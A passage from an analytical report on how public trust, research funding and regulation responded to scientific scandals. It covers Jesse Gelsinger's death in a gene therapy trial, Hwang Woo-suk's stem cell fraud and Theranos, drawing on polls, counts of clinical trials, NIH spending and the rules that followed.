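Polls on gene therapy are harder to connect to events. VCU began its surveys in 2001, two years after Gelsinger's death, so it had no figure from before he died. In September 2003, eight months after the FDA stopped American trials because of the French leukaemias, VCU (2003) found that 54 per cent of Americans thought changing a baby's genes to reduce the risk of serious disease was "taking medical advances too far", while 41 per cent called it appropriate. Sixty-one per cent said they would be unlikely to use genetic therapies to live longer. However, none of these people was considering treatment for an illness, and their reluctance may have had nothing to do with the trials.

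*The Public and the Gene-Editing Revolution* (Blendon, Gorski and Benson, 2016) brought together 17 American polls from three decades. According to a summary in Becker's Hospital Review, *What does the public really think of gene editing?*, between 65 and 87 per cent of respondents supported gene therapy to cure otherwise fatal diseases, 64 per cent thought the federal government should fund research on it, and 59 per cent thought the FDA should approve it.

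The last two figures come from one January 2016 poll, STAT and Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The Public and Genetic Editing, Testing, and Therapy* (2016). The pollsters first told respondents that some people opposed gene therapy because of health risks, or because they thought it unnatural or open to unethical use. Majorities still supported it, 16 years after Gelsinger's death. Only 480 people answered these questions, but the lead of 64 to 30 per cent on funding is far too large for sampling error to explain.

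It is less clear what people were supporting. Center for Genetics and Society's *Public Opposes Human Germline “Enhancement” by Overwhelming Majority* objects that hypothetical questions assume the treatment works. The Center, which campaigns against genetic changes that children would inherit, made this point about embryos, but it also applies to ordinary gene therapy. Someone who thinks gene therapists hide deaths can still say the FDA should approve a cure.

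Wording also greatly affects the results. According to Becker's, 84 per cent approved of gene editing to prevent children from inheriting a usually fatal disease. In the 2016 poll, after hearing the arguments on both sides, only 26 per cent wanted it to be legal to change the genes of unborn babies to reduce their risk of serious disease. With a gap that large, we could not detect a five-point shift caused by a scandal unless pollsters had asked exactly the same question before and after it. We therefore cannot tell from the range of 65 to 87 per cent whether support dipped in 2000 and recovered.

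Surveys in other countries had similar results. *What do people think about genetic engineering?* (Ramos, Almeida and Olsson, 2023) reviewed 53 published surveys from 1987 to 2020, 30 of them from 2012 or earlier. Respondents across countries considered gene therapy for disease desirable. *Views of the Swiss public towards gene editing* (Ormond, Kijewski and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of 3,855 people in Switzerland in autumn 2023. About 76 per cent agreed with editing a patient's own genes to cure a life-threatening disease, provided the changes would not pass to children. Support was lower for milder diseases.

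The most recent American figures are less favourable. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Human Gene Editing* (Renner, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 2,517 adults, conducted for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025. Of these, 60.5 per cent expected human gene editing to be at least somewhat beneficial to society, while 85.7 per cent expected it to be at least somewhat risky. On federal funding, 41.0 per cent were in favour and 41.4 per cent against.

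The difference between that 41 per cent and the 64 per cent of 2016 does not show that support has collapsed, because the questions were different. The 2016 question was about gene therapy for disease. The Wisconsin researchers asked about gene editing in general, just after explaining that it could alter future generations and enhance human traits. They also offered a neutral answer, which 17.6 per cent chose. Their survey cannot show how the deaths of Sarepta's patients affected support, because it was done three months after those deaths became news and has no earlier reading for comparison. It also cannot show the effect of the Shanghai girl's death, which became news nine months after the survey.

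In the 2016 poll, taken three months after the *Wall Street Journal* exposed Theranos, 57 per cent of respondents believed that genetic tests for predicting disease were mostly accurate and reliable, 24 per cent did not, and 56 per cent said they would take a test for their risk of Alzheimer's disease. Theranos sold ordinary blood tests, so this is at best an indirect sign that its failure had not made Americans suspicious of laboratories in general.

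### Trust in Hwang's own country

South Koreans had far more reason than Americans to feel betrayed. For *The Never-Ending Myth* (2009), Youn, Kang and Kim gave questionnaires to students at two Seoul universities in March 2006, and each student had to find somebody of a specified sex and age to fill one in. Respondents rated their trust in Hwang and in stem cell research at each stage of the affair. The 398 usable replies matched the population's mix of ages fairly well, except among people over 60, but the sample was not random because it was made up of students' friends and relatives.

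Both ratings changed little after the first *PD Notebook* broadcast in November 2005, or after it emerged that the programme's reporters had pressed a source with threats. Trust fell steeply after young biologists pointed out the manipulated photographs online, and it kept falling during the official investigations. Youn and colleagues conclude that journalists could not move public opinion without scientific expertise.

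A simpler explanation may be that Koreans tolerated misconduct as long as they thought the results were real. The first broadcast was about how Hwang had obtained human eggs, so people could believe the accusation and still expect the cures. The biologists, however, showed that his data looked false.

Respondents were also recalling in March how they had felt in November, so some who were embarrassed at having believed Hwang may have remembered doubting him earlier than they did. The survey ended about two months after the university's final report, too soon to tell whether trust in the field recovered.

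Before the scandal, trust in stem cell research was weakly related to political attitudes. Afterwards, the correlation between authoritarian views and trust in the research rose from 0.2–0.3 to 0.4–0.5, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People with authoritarian views also became more hostile to the broadcaster that had exposed Hwang. In online discussions, his remaining defenders described him as a man of humble origins brought down by jealous rivals, and they had lost trust in the university, the prosecutors and the press.

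*How Could a Scientist Become a National Celebrity?*, a study written in 2007 and 2008, argues that foreign reporters exaggerated how blindly Koreans supported Hwang, because most stopped actively supporting him within a month or two of his confession. Sympathy for him lasted longer. At the end of 2005, 69 per cent of 762 respondents to a popular science magazine's internet poll wanted to give him another chance. A year later, 76.8 per cent of 700 respondents to a newspaper's internet poll were sympathetic. Anyone could vote in these polls, so his fans were probably overrepresented.

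Pledges to donate eggs are a better test of trust, because a donor has to undergo surgery. By early December 2005, Hwang's main fan website had collected 725 pledges. At the end of the month, its manager closed the discussion. Some angry members gathered elsewhere but made few new pledges, so Koreans could still feel sorry for Hwang when they were no longer willing to give him their eggs.

The study attributes the quick change of heart to what people had wanted from Hwang. Most had seen him as a way to make South Korea a leading scientific nation, so when he failed them, they could stop supporting him without giving up that ambition. *Between Fraud and Hope* likewise found that the government and the scientific community remained hopeful about stem cells.

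Youn and colleagues compare the Hwang affair with one in the Netherlands. In April 1990 the chemist Henk Buck announced a way to stop the AIDS virus from infecting cells, and said that AIDS would be a thing of the past within a few years. Dutch reporters worried from the start that the claims were hasty, and within days a colleague called the work nonsense. By the time Buck's university asked *Science* to retract the paper that August, the public had largely lost interest. Buck had raised as much false hope as Hwang, but fewer people had had time to attach their pride to his work.

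### How scientists and reporters rescued the promise

The discrediting of the Korean results threatened a British research programme that Parliament had approved because of hopeful forecasts. Kitzinger followed what scientists and officials told newspapers, television and radio in the weeks after the exposure. At first, several of them spoke as if the whole field had suffered. Colin Blakemore, head of the Medical Research Council, a major public funder, told the BBC on 23 December 2005 that it was a "terrible, terrible setback" for science as a whole. By 10 January he was calling the setback temporary and pointing out that many stem cell researchers did not use cloning.

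Kitzinger calls such moves boundary management, meaning that speakers redefined the field to exclude the fraud. British scientists who had been courting Hwang as a collaborator dropped him at once, and one said that their collaboration was "over before it had even started". Others set Britain apart from Korea by blaming Korean nationalism and praising Britain's regulator. The most important distinction was between cloning and work on embryos left over from fertility treatment. Stephen Minger, a London researcher, said the scandal would have a minimal effect on stem cell biology because "cloning and stem cells are different things".

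Minger was right that most laboratories used leftover embryos. But in 2004 and 2005 supporters had presented Hwang's success as progress for embryonic stem cells in general. Mark Henderson of *The Times* wrote at the time of a "new era of designer medicine". On 30 December 2005 he called the idea of tailor-made cells for millions of patients "monumentally far-fetched", because there would never be enough human eggs. Opponents of cloning had made much the same objection in 2004, but Henderson used it to argue that Hwang's disgrace did not matter.

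The whole field had received credit for a success, but only one man and his technique were blamed for a fraud. If other fields assign credit and blame this way, a scandal will do little harm to the reputation of anyone who can plausibly claim to be doing something else.

One scientist found it awkward to lower expectations. In December 2006 Austin Smith, the new director of a stem cell centre in Cambridge, said that the benefits of cloning research had been oversold. Six weeks later the *Guardian* printed a clarification that he supported the best of that research and opposed a proposed ban on human–animal hybrid embryos. By then scientists were lobbying against the ban, and the press was carrying warnings that patients would die because of it.

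Kitzinger concluded in 2008 that the crisis was over as far as public debate in the media was concerned. She studied speakers, not audiences, so we do not know whether viewers accepted the distinctions or stopped paying attention.

Newspapers have covered gene therapy favourably despite its past failures. Hilberg and colleagues analysed 176 articles published in three British and three American newspapers from January 2020 to April 2023 and found the coverage "consistently positive". Reporters mentioned deaths and failed trials, but usually as obstacles that scientists had since overcome. Critical articles were mostly about price, which had reached $3.5 million a patient for one haemophilia treatment, and about families who could not get treatment. The researchers had expected experience with real products to make reporting more measured, and were struck by how little it had done so.

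By 2020, though, newspapers had good news to report. The FDA had licensed several gene therapies, and some children were alive because of them. The sample leaves out the years around 2000, so we cannot tell whether newspapers stayed hopeful after Gelsinger's death or regained their enthusiasm only when treatments arrived. It also ends before the deaths of Sarepta's patients.

### Testing the backlash thesis

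The backlash thesis requires distrust to spread from the culprit to his field. This happened in South Korea, at least for some months, where Youn's respondents lost trust in stem cell research as well as in Hwang. Americans with no moral objection to the research show no sign of such a spread. Either Hwang was too distant to affect them, or most people blame the individual rather than the field.

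A domestic scandal would help decide between these explanations. Gelsinger's death was one, but there is no gene therapy poll from 1998 or 1999 to compare with later ones. Any lasting damage must have been limited, though, because by 2016 twice as many Americans wanted the government to fund gene therapy research as did not.

Even the Korean result only partly fits the thesis, which is about overpromising. Koreans lost trust because of fraud. They had hardly begun to wait for Hwang's cures when they learned that his data were false. Delays alone did not end public support elsewhere. Majorities still favoured gene therapy research after decades of late treatments, and stem cell research after the treatments promised in 2000 for "within 5 to 10 years" failed to arrive on time.

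Distrust may also spread from science in general to a particular field. Renner and colleagues grouped respondents by how far they accepted the authority of science, a measure that includes trust in science as a source of knowledge. In the lowest-scoring group, 59.7 per cent expected little or no benefit to society from gene editing, against 24.3 per cent in the highest. A single survey cannot prove that distrust came first, but if it did, a general loss of confidence in science, such as the one Chan documented from early 2025, could hurt gene editing more than any scandal within the field.

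The same survey suggests that politicians are unlikely to gain from distrust of researchers. Of those surveyed, 61.4 per cent thought it very or extremely important for university scientists to help direct the development of gene editing, compared with about 20 per cent for elected officials and 19 per cent for large technology companies.

### Patients, volunteers and investors

Sobkowicz argues that damage to trust can go unseen because it is concentrated in small groups. This may be true of medical failures, since the people they affect most are too few to noticeably change the results of national polls. Suppose that one adult in 200 has a close relative who might join a gene therapy trial (the figure is invented). A poll of 1,000 people would reach about five of them. If all five lost their trust, the national result would move by only half a percentage point, which pollsters would not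 notice, yet the trials could run out of volunteers.

The patients' advocates who spoke up after Gelsinger's death mostly wanted the research to continue under better rules. Abbey Meyers, who led an American alliance of rare-disease patients' groups, told PBS (1999) that December that gene therapy "should absolutely proceed", but she had little faith in the people overseeing it. She said that when she and others asked investigators to change their consent forms, the investigators replied that their hospitals' review boards dictated the wording, and the FDA replied that it had no power to force a change. Like Gelsinger's father, she had lost trust in the researchers' conduct but still had hope for the treatment.

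Advocates are not typical patients, and sicker people are not always more willing to accept gene therapy. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Public Attitudes About the Use of Gene Therapy in Mainland China*, surveyed 21,880 people and concluded that poorer health and lower incomes may make people less willing to accept it. In Belgium, Locquet, Reckelbus and colleagues (2026), in *Public perceptions and willingness to accept somatic gene therapy*, list low enrolment in trials among the reasons for the field's slow progress. Low enrolment does not prove distrust, because distance, strict entry criteria and other factors also keep patients out of trials.

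Medical researchers still remember Jesse Gelsinger's death in 1999. Caplan, the bioethicist who had advised the University of Pennsylvania, told WHYY in *In clinical trials, the fate of Jesse Gelsinger echoes still* that when colleagues want to try a new treatment in people, "I hear all the time the echo of the death of Jesse Gelsinger". That memory may lead doctors to run safer trials or to run none at all, and a survey of the public would not detect either effect.

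Investors had a different worry. MIT Technology Review (January 2000) asked whether Gelsinger's death was the final blow for gene therapy, and remarked that entrepreneurs who meet such a disaster cannot tell whether the setback is temporary or permanent. Investors may sell their shares without thinking that anyone lied, because they expect regulators to be slower and other investors to be more nervous. BMO's 2025 survey on Sarepta did measure investors' distrust, but only of one company's managers, and investors who rated them poorly could still put their money into a competitor's gene therapy.

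## What happened to funding and research activity

Gene therapists often recall losing their funding after Jesse Gelsinger's death. Guangping Gao, who was then studying vectors at the University of Pennsylvania, told Science News that the field went "from a place of hype to no hope at all" and spent five to ten years in a dark age. The magazine also reported funding cuts, closed laboratories and researchers who switched to other work. Records of new trials and NIH spending point to a smaller decline, and public funding fell later than most accounts suggest.

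### New trials after 1999

Since 1997, Edelstein, Abedi and colleagues had been collecting records of every gene therapy trial they could find. Their 2004 paper, *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide 1989–2004*, reports 113 new trials in 1999, the most in any year until then, and 53 in 2003, the fewest since 1996. A reader in 2004 could reasonably have concluded from this 53 per cent fall that the field was collapsing.

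The 2007 update listed 116 trials for 1999 and 81 for 2003, a fall of 30 per cent. The first count had missed about a third of the 2003 trials, probably because news of recent trials was slow to reach the database. There were 95 new trials in 2004, 98 in 2005 and 97 in 2006, so by 2006 the field had regained nearly half of the 35 trials a year it had lost.

The 2004 paper lists 94 new trials in 2000, 96 in 2001 and 76 in 2002, all of which are probably a little low. The totals for 2000 and 2001 were below the peak but higher than in any year before 1999. The 17 per cent drop in 2000 was not unusual, since the number of new trials had fallen by 23 per cent in 1996 and by 19 per cent in 1998. The 1996 drop came straight after Orkin and Motulsky's report and may have been partly due to it, but no comparable event preceded the 1998 drop.

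The database has gaps because French regulators gave Edelstein and colleagues no information and an Australian register was confidential. The yearly figures in the 2004 paper also cover only 790 of the 918 trials then in the database. The series is most reliable for the United States, which published its trials and accounted for two-thirds of the total. Trends elsewhere could differ. According to Clinica's *GTAC (Gene Therapy Advisory Committee) reports state of UK gene therapy R&D*, the number of British trials rose threefold in 2000, the year the FDA halted the University of Pennsylvania's trials. But Britain had run only 72 trials since 1992, so a few approvals could produce such a jump.

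A count of new trials also doesn't show how slowly they proceeded. Maria Grazia Roncarolo's team in Milan was testing a different gene therapy for SCID from the one that caused leukaemia. The team was allowed to enrol only one patient at a time and took eight years to treat the first 14. By January 2004, 84 per cent of all the trials were small, early ones that mainly tested safety, and only 2.6 per cent had reached the late stages that usually come before a licence. Researchers waiting for treatments to reach patients could fairly call the decade lost, even though regulators went on approving nearly 100 new trials a year.

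### NIH spending

The NIH was spending about $200 million a year on gene therapy in 1995. In 1999 Varmus announced an 80 per cent rise. If he was measuring from the 1995 figure, spending had reached about $360 million by the time Gelsinger died. It then rose to $410 million in the 2003 fiscal year (NIH, 2004).

| Year | New gene therapy trials worldwide | NIH spending on gene therapy |
|---|---|---|
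| 1999 | 113, later revised to 116 | about $360 million (estimate) |
| 2000 | 94 | – |
| 2001 | 96 | – |
| 2002 | 76 | – |
| 2003 | 53, later revised to 81 | $410 million |
| 2004 | 95 | $391 million |
| 2005 | 98 | $355 million |
| 2006 | 97 | $356 million |
| 2007 | – | $325 million |

Gene therapy funding still grew more slowly than the NIH budget as a whole. Congress doubled that budget between 1998 and 2003, and The Scientist's *NIH Budget Maintains Doubling Momentum* reported a third consecutive annual rise of about 14 per cent, to $20.3 billion for 2001. On these figures, gene therapy's share of the budget fell from about 2.3 per cent in 1999 to 1.5 per cent in 2003. Its researchers received only about $50 million of the more than $11 billion that Congress added.

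Some gene therapy researchers did very well after Gelsinger's death. In December 2000, 15 months later, the University of Washington's *UW receives $12.83 million for gene therapy research* (2000) announced a grant that would help support 15 investigators, along with a $5.3 million grant from that October. Their leader had founded the American Society of Gene Therapy. An established centre like his could withstand a scandal more easily than a young scientist applying for a first grant, and national funding totals would not show that difference.

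The NIH's spending on gene therapy began to fall only after 2003. In 2007 it was $325 million, 21 per cent less than in 2003 before adjusting for inflation (NIH, 2008). NIH grants usually last several years, so a loss of confidence between 1999 and 2003 could have reduced total spending only later, as old grants ended and fewer new ones replaced them. The NIH's whole budget had also stopped growing quickly. But spending on genetics in general rose from $4.2 billion to $4.9 billion between 2003 and 2007, so a tight budget cannot be the whole explanation.

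NIH spending on stem cell research rose from $521 million in 2003 to $657 million in 2007, while gene therapy funding fell. British kidney patients had moved their hopes from pig organs to stem cells, but these figures cannot show whether NIH money moved from gene therapy to stem cells in a similar way, because a single project may count towards both totals. *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2025) also explains that NIH does not budget by category, but works out the totals afterwards from the projects it has chosen to fund. The fall in gene therapy funding was therefore the sum of many separate decisions, some of which may simply have been rejections of weak proposals.

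In 2008 the NIH began using software that sorts projects by the words in their descriptions. Its total for gene therapy dropped to $249 million that year, 39 per cent below the 2003 figure, but at least part of this drop is probably an effect of the new counting method. The total for genetics rose from $4.9 billion in 2007 to $7.6 billion in 2012, and it is hard to believe that the work in laboratories changed that much. Excluding $60 million of economic stimulus money in 2009 and 2010, the NIH reported spending between $221 million and $256 million a year on gene therapy from 2009 to 2015. It has since changed the method again to reduce double counting, and warns that some of the falls it reports for 2025 are not real decreases (NIH, 2026).

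### The deaths and the stock market

Private investment is harder to track because companies seldom publish what they spend on a single technique. In the months after Gelsinger's death, Scrip's *Gene Therapy Trials and Tribulations* reported that executives saw no effect on their trials or long-term plans, partly because few companies used adenovirus vectors. The executives had a reason to play down any effect, since they had investors to reassure. Adenovirus was the second most common vector in Edelstein and colleagues' database, used in 26 per cent of all trials, so the executives' explanation holds only if university teams ran most of those trials.

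Young biotechnology companies with nothing to sell have to raise new money every year or two, so the stock market crash that began in March 2000 hit them hard. Edelstein and colleagues attribute the slowdown in trials to the deaths and illnesses and to the regulators' response, and do not consider the market.

The timing of the declines helps somewhat to separate their causes. In 2000, when Gelsinger's death was fresh and many companies still had cash from the boom, the number of new trials fell no more than it had in 1996 or 1998. The larger drop in 2002 coincided with the bottom of the market and came mostly before the French leukaemias caused alarm at the end of that year. By 2003 companies were short of money, the FDA had stopped American trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells, and researchers had a new reason to fear retroviruses, which 28 per cent of all trials had used.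 Trial counts alone cannot show how much each of these contributed to the 2003 low. But the timing suggests that Gelsinger's death on its own reduced the number of trials less than popular accounts claim.

NIH funding is another check because it does not depend on share prices. It kept rising through the crash and fell while the market was recovering, so the crash cannot explain the decline in public funding after 2003. The leukaemias might explain it, and so might a decade of trials that had produced little benefit.

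A better test would compare trials by vector, because the crash hurt every company, while Gelsinger's death involved adenovirus and the leukaemias involved retroviruses. If trials using that event's vector fell after each event while the others held steady, the harm to patients would be the likely cause. This requires yearly counts for each vector, but the 2004 paper gives only totals for the whole period from 1989.

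### Moving to another vector

By January 2004 only 19 of the 918 trials (about 2 per cent) had used AAV, which later became the main vector for treatments such as Luxturna and Elevidys. Jude Samulski, who was then avoiding the words "gene therapy", helped found AskBio in 2001, during the crash. James Wilson, who had directed the institute where Gelsinger died, was among the researchers, including Gao, who had identified new AAV vectors by 2010. Many later trials used those vectors.

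Fear of another death surely helped move researchers towards AAV as a safer tool, but they would have had good reason to take it up even if the adenovirus trials had gone smoothly. By 1994, before anyone died, Samulski and his student Xiao Xiao had shown that a gene delivered by AAV kept working for an animal's whole life, while other vectors lasted only weeks. Samulski recalls that nobody believed them at first.

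Parents' foundations kept some laboratories open with money that does not appear in NIH tables or venture capital reports. They had strong reasons to fund a treatment for their own children's disease and much less reason to care about gene therapy's reputation.

### Growth since 2013

The number of new gene therapy trials stayed at about 100 a year from 1999 to 2012, then rose to a peak of 246 in 2020, according to the Rett Syndrome Research Trust's *3900 Trials and Counting* (2025). *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide to 2023* (Ginn, Mandwie and colleagues, 2024) lists 3,900 trials as of March 2023, more than four times the total in January 2004. Some use treatments that did not exist in 1999, such as gene editing, so part of the growth comes from new techniques rather than a revival of the old ones.

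The NIH does not seem to have led the revival of gene therapy. Its spending on the field was flat from 2013 to 2015, when the number of trials was already growing, and it put only $15 million to $26 million a year into the trials themselves. AJMC's *An Updated Snapshot of Gene Therapy Clinical Trials Worldwide* (2024) lists substantial commercial investment, gene editing and better ways of getting genes into cells among the causes of the growth.

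Companies came back after treatments started to work. Roncarolo's team reported in 2009 that it had successfully treated children with SCID using a retrovirus, without causing leukaemia. Katherine High, who had worked on a gene therapy for haemophilia since the 1990s, co-founded Spark Therapeutics in 2013, and the company won FDA approval for Luxturna in 2017. An improved version of her haemophilia treatment was still in late-stage trials in 2021, about 20 years after the first patients received the treatment. Investors were willing to return once they had evidence that a product could reach the market, even if public trust had not recovered.

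Much of the new activity is in China, which had three trials in the 2004 database and 651 in the 2023 one, or 17 per cent of the world total. According to Clinical Trials Arena, China became the first country to approve a commercial gene therapy in 2003, a head and neck cancer treatment called Gendicine, when American and European regulators had become more cautious. Scientists who found one country's rules too slow could in principle work in another. The Rett Syndrome Research Trust cautions that many Chinese trials never report results, so the number of trials overstates what doctors have learned.

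By early 2025 companies and universities were developing more than 4,400 gene, cell and RNA therapies, according to the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy's *Written Comment for Senate Appropriations Hearing on U.S. Biomedical Innovation*. The number had grown by 7 per cent in 2024. That count came before the FDA announced its investigation of Elevidys, so it does not show whether the deaths of Sarepta's patients discouraged anyone outside the company.

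### Stem cell money in South Korea and California

Korean stem cell research continued after Hwang's fraud, even though he was its most famous scientist and had received much of its public money. *Between Fraud and Hope* found that his colleagues in the field stopped publishing in international journals only temporarily and that the government kept funding them, still convinced of the economic value of stem cells. Papers usually appear a year or more after the laboratory work, so some published in 2006 would have described research finished before the scandal broke.

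President Lee Myung-bak gave a gloomier account in September 2011, when he promised about 100 billion won ($89 million) for stem cell research the following year. AFP's *S. Korea to revive stem cell research after scandal* (2011) reported his view that the affair had caused "inevitable damage to the entire stem cell research community" and that other countries had since pulled ahead. Lee had reason to emphasize the damage because he was asking for money. South Korea could also have fallen behind while still publishing steadily, if research in other countries grew faster. Either way, the government responded to the scandal by spending more, because it still wanted an industry, as it had when it was celebrating Hwang.

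American public funders hardly reacted. The NIH spent $40 million on human embryonic stem cells in 2005, $38 million in 2006 and $42 million in 2007. President Bush's limits kept these sums small, so there may have been little to cut.

California's voters have twice approved bonds for stem cell research. In November 2004, nine months after Hwang's first paper, 59 per cent voted for $3 billion in bonds, following a campaign that featured patients who hoped for cures. In November 2020, 51 per cent voted for another $5.5 billion. Between the votes, Hwang's fraud was exposed and few stem cell treatments reached routine use.

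The eight-point drop may be the clearest sign anywhere that the public was growing tired of waiting for cures, though a majority still agreed to pay nearly twice as much as before. Other things had also changed. In 2009 President Obama had lifted Bush's limits on federal funding, which were largely why the state had stepped in, and in 2020 the pandemic had damaged the economy. Some voters may have thought the research was worthwhile but that California no longer needed to pay for it.

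### Blood-testing companies after Theranos

Theranos raised more than $700 million, much of it from rich individuals and families, including Rupert Murdoch and the Waltons, who own much of Walmart. Investors who specialise in health companies had mostly stayed away, so they had less to learn from the scandal. In March 2017, less than a year and a half after the *Wall Street Journal*'s first article, the Californian company Grail announced it had raised more than $900 million to develop a blood test for cancer, more in a single round than Theranos had raised in its whole existence.

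Grail drew ordinary tubes of blood and planned large clinical studies, so its backers did not have to believe in a device like Theranos's Edison. One company cannot show what happened to the whole industry, and smaller firms offering finger-prick tests may have found investors much warier. But Grail's success in raising money makes it unlikely that investors abandoned blood testing in general.

NIH spending on genetic testing fell from $272 million in fiscal year 2013 to $161 million in fiscal year 2015, according to the agency's table for those years. The drop came before the Theranos scandal, though it could easily be mistaken for an effect of it. The 2015 fiscal year ended about two weeks before the *Wall Street Journal* published its first article on the company.

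## The rules that followed the failures

Regulators changed their demands on gene therapy researchers within weeks of Jesse Gelsinger's death, whereas public funding for the field began to fall about four years later. Usually, somebody exposes a failure, an agency investigates, politicians hold hearings, the agency announces measures, and inspectors then enforce them or fail to. The reforms that followed the medical scandals stalled at different stages of this process.

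### Exposure, investigation and hearings in the Gelsinger case

The FDA stopped the Pennsylvania trial as soon as it learned of the death. It then searched its files for other trials that put adenovirus into the bloodstream or the liver, found 12, and telephoned each sponsor (the person or organisation legally responsible for the trial). According to the NIH's *Minutes of Symposium and Meeting* (1999), the agency told sponsors to revise their consent forms and ask enrolled patients to consent again. Sponsors also agreed to limit doses to 2 trillion virus particles, about a twentieth of Gelsinger's dose. The FDA put the one trial that exceeded this limit on clinical hold.

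The RAC discussed the case in public from 8 to 10 December 1999. About 450 people attended each of the first two days, among them Gelsinger's family. Steven Raper, the trial's surgeon, admitted that the team should have contacted the FDA after a worrying liver result in its 13th volunteer. The RAC had required the team to infuse the virus into a vein, and Mark Batshaw apologised for not telling the committee that they had switched to an artery of the liver. The FDA had known about the switch and thought the artery safer.

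An FDA reviewer, Thomas Eggerman, then explained how the team had broken its own stopping rule. A single severe reaction (grade 3 on a standard scale) should have halted the trial until the FDA and the university's ethics board accepted an explanation. After one such reaction in the fourth group of volunteers, the FDA allowed the team to treat another person, who also reacted severely. The team treated another volunteer without asking, and that person had a severe reaction too. It sent the FDA a summary about two months later, then moved to a higher dose without the usual discussion.

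The FDA normally keeps such findings confidential at this stage. Its commissioner had to give special approval for the presentation, according to the RAC's final report, *Assessment of Adenoviral Vector Safety and Toxicity* (2002). Much of what the public learned about the trial therefore depended on the RAC holding its meetings in public.

Senator Bill Frist held a hearing on 2 February 2000 and called the system for protecting patients a "multisystem failure" (California Healthline, 2000). By his second hearing, on 25 May, the FDA had stepped up its inspections and found problems elsewhere. William Raub, an official of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA and the NIH, described them to the senators. Two children's cancer trials had used a stock of virus that nobody had properly tested for HIV or hepatitis C. A heart researcher in Boston had enrolled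 patients who did not qualify. Raub (2000) said that the vast majority of the shortcomings were not unique to gene therapy, and the government used this to justify reforming all medical research on people.

Raub also explained that President Clinton had asked for a plan because he feared that public uncertainty about safety would discourage people from joining trials and so hold back medical progress, which is a version of the backlash thesis.

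### What the new rules required of an investigator

HHS (2000) announced measures for gene therapy in March 2000 and broader ones for clinical research on 23 May. The NIH then made two changes to its guidelines, which bind researchers at any institution that receives NIH money for work on recombinant DNA.

| Date | What an investigator or sponsor had to do | What the measure depended on |
|---|---|---|
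| March 2000 | Send the FDA a plan for monitoring a gene therapy trial, including the monitors' training and experience | The FDA's power to stop trials |
| May 2000 | Take training in research ethics and the protection of volunteers | NIH grants |
| May 2000 | Include a monitoring plan in grant applications for small, early trials | NIH grants |
| May 2000 | Ask volunteers for consent again, in writing, after a death or serious illness linked to the same or a similar treatment | Guidance on existing consent rules |
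| May 2000 | Tell volunteers about any financial interest in the trial | Policies that the NIH and FDA had still to write |
| May 2000 | Pay up to $250,000 for repeated violations, or $1 million for an institution | A new law |
| October 2000 | Enrol nobody in a gene therapy trial until the RAC has finished its review | NIH grants |
| November 2001 | Report unexpected serious harm that the treatment may have caused within 15 days, or seven if it is fatal or life-threatening | NIH grants |

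The monitoring plans addressed the main fault at Pennsylvania, where the investigators had not followed their protocol. Monitors check that a team follows its protocol, but the sponsor chooses them and they report to the sponsor. In some gene therapy trials, the investigator was also the sponsor. HHS recognised the problem in March and said the NIH would develop procedures for more independent oversight.

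HHS expected institutions to audit their consent records, and for particularly risky trials it suggested that an observer watch as volunteers were asked for their consent. An audit might have helped Gelsinger, because the form he signed did not mention that some monkeys had died after high doses of the virus, although the form the FDA originally reviewed did.

The rules on conflicts of interest came more slowly. *The Wall Street Journal* later valued James Wilson's shares in Genovo at $13.5 million, according to *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger*. HHS promised public discussions and then new policies. In NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), a working group that advised the NIH director called telling volunteers about a conflict "necessary but not sufficient" and asked for closer attention to how institutions resolve such conflicts. Arthur Caplan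 later told WHYY that the handling of conflicts had really improved, because researchers now know they should not own stock in what they study. He was less sure that volunteers read the longer consent forms, and he worried that the extra paperwork made trials more expensive and drove some doctors away.

None of the measures limited what scientists or companies could promise the public. The closest thing to a limit was a change in terminology. Amy Patterson, who ran the NIH office that supported the RAC, told the Senate in February that "gene transfer" was perhaps a more accurate name than "gene therapy" until there was better evidence of benefit. She noted that 89 per cent of the 372 registered trials were early tests of safety (Patterson, 2000). Her office used the new term in its rules, but newspapers and companies kept the old one.

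### A rule older than the scandal

The NIH proposed the requirement to wait for the RAC in August 1999, before Gelsinger's death. The FDA had 30 days to review a proposed trial, but the RAC met only four times a year, so some patients received a novel treatment before the committee had discussed it. The RAC backed a revised proposal on 3 September, two weeks before Gelsinger died. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (2000), the agency did not adopt it then because the death led to a wider review of the RAC's role. This delayed the requirement by about a year.

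The delay did not make the rule much stronger. Until 1997 the RAC could approve or reject novel trials, and the working group thought that losing this power had probably made gene therapists take its advice less seriously. But RAC members told the group that they mainly wanted to review trials before anyone enrolled. Under the final rule, investigators had to reply in writing to the RAC's recommendations but did not have to follow them.

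### How the duty to report harm became narrower

The NIH had always required gene therapists to report every serious adverse event immediately, whatever its cause. After the under-reporting in adenovirus trials came to light, the agency first proposed to spell out this duty and to stop companies from labelling reports confidential.

The RAC had objected to such labels before Gelsinger's death, after companies began marking reports "confidential" that summer. Companies replied that they already reported to the FDA. Raub supported them, since a joint analysis by the two agencies found that researchers had reported the events to the FDA properly and on time. Most of the information missing from the NIH's files was therefore in the FDA's confidential ones. The agencies quickly fixed part of this problem by having the FDA notify the NIH every week, from December 1999, of the reports it received.

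Some RAC members also doubted that the committee could handle every report. The FDA was receiving 20 to 30 reports of serious events in gene therapy trials each week, and about 30 of its medical officers shared the reading. In mid-2000 the RAC dropped its demand for immediate notice of every adverse event, as BioCentury's *RAC retreats a bit on adverse events* (2000) reported.

The final rule, NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (2001), adopted the FDA's narrower standard. Investigators now had to report an event promptly only if it was serious, unexpected and possibly caused by the treatment. If a cancer patient died because a tumour had spread, the investigator could report the death in an annual summary. If the patient died of liver failure that nobody had seen with that treatment before, the investigator had seven days to report it. The NIH expected more researchers to comply if both agencies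 had the same requirements.

Two industry associations, four companies and two patients' groups still opposed sending the NIH raw reports. The NIH still required the reports, but it dropped its plan to treat none of them as trade secrets. Instead, it would judge each claim of confidentiality separately and would not publish information it accepted as confidential without the owner's agreement. In return for the narrower duty, the public got a new safety board that would look for patterns across trials every quarter and report them to the RAC.

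The reform therefore reduced what researchers had to report promptly. This may still have been an improvement, because a narrow rule that people follow produces more information than a broad one that almost everyone ignores.

### Were research subjects any safer?

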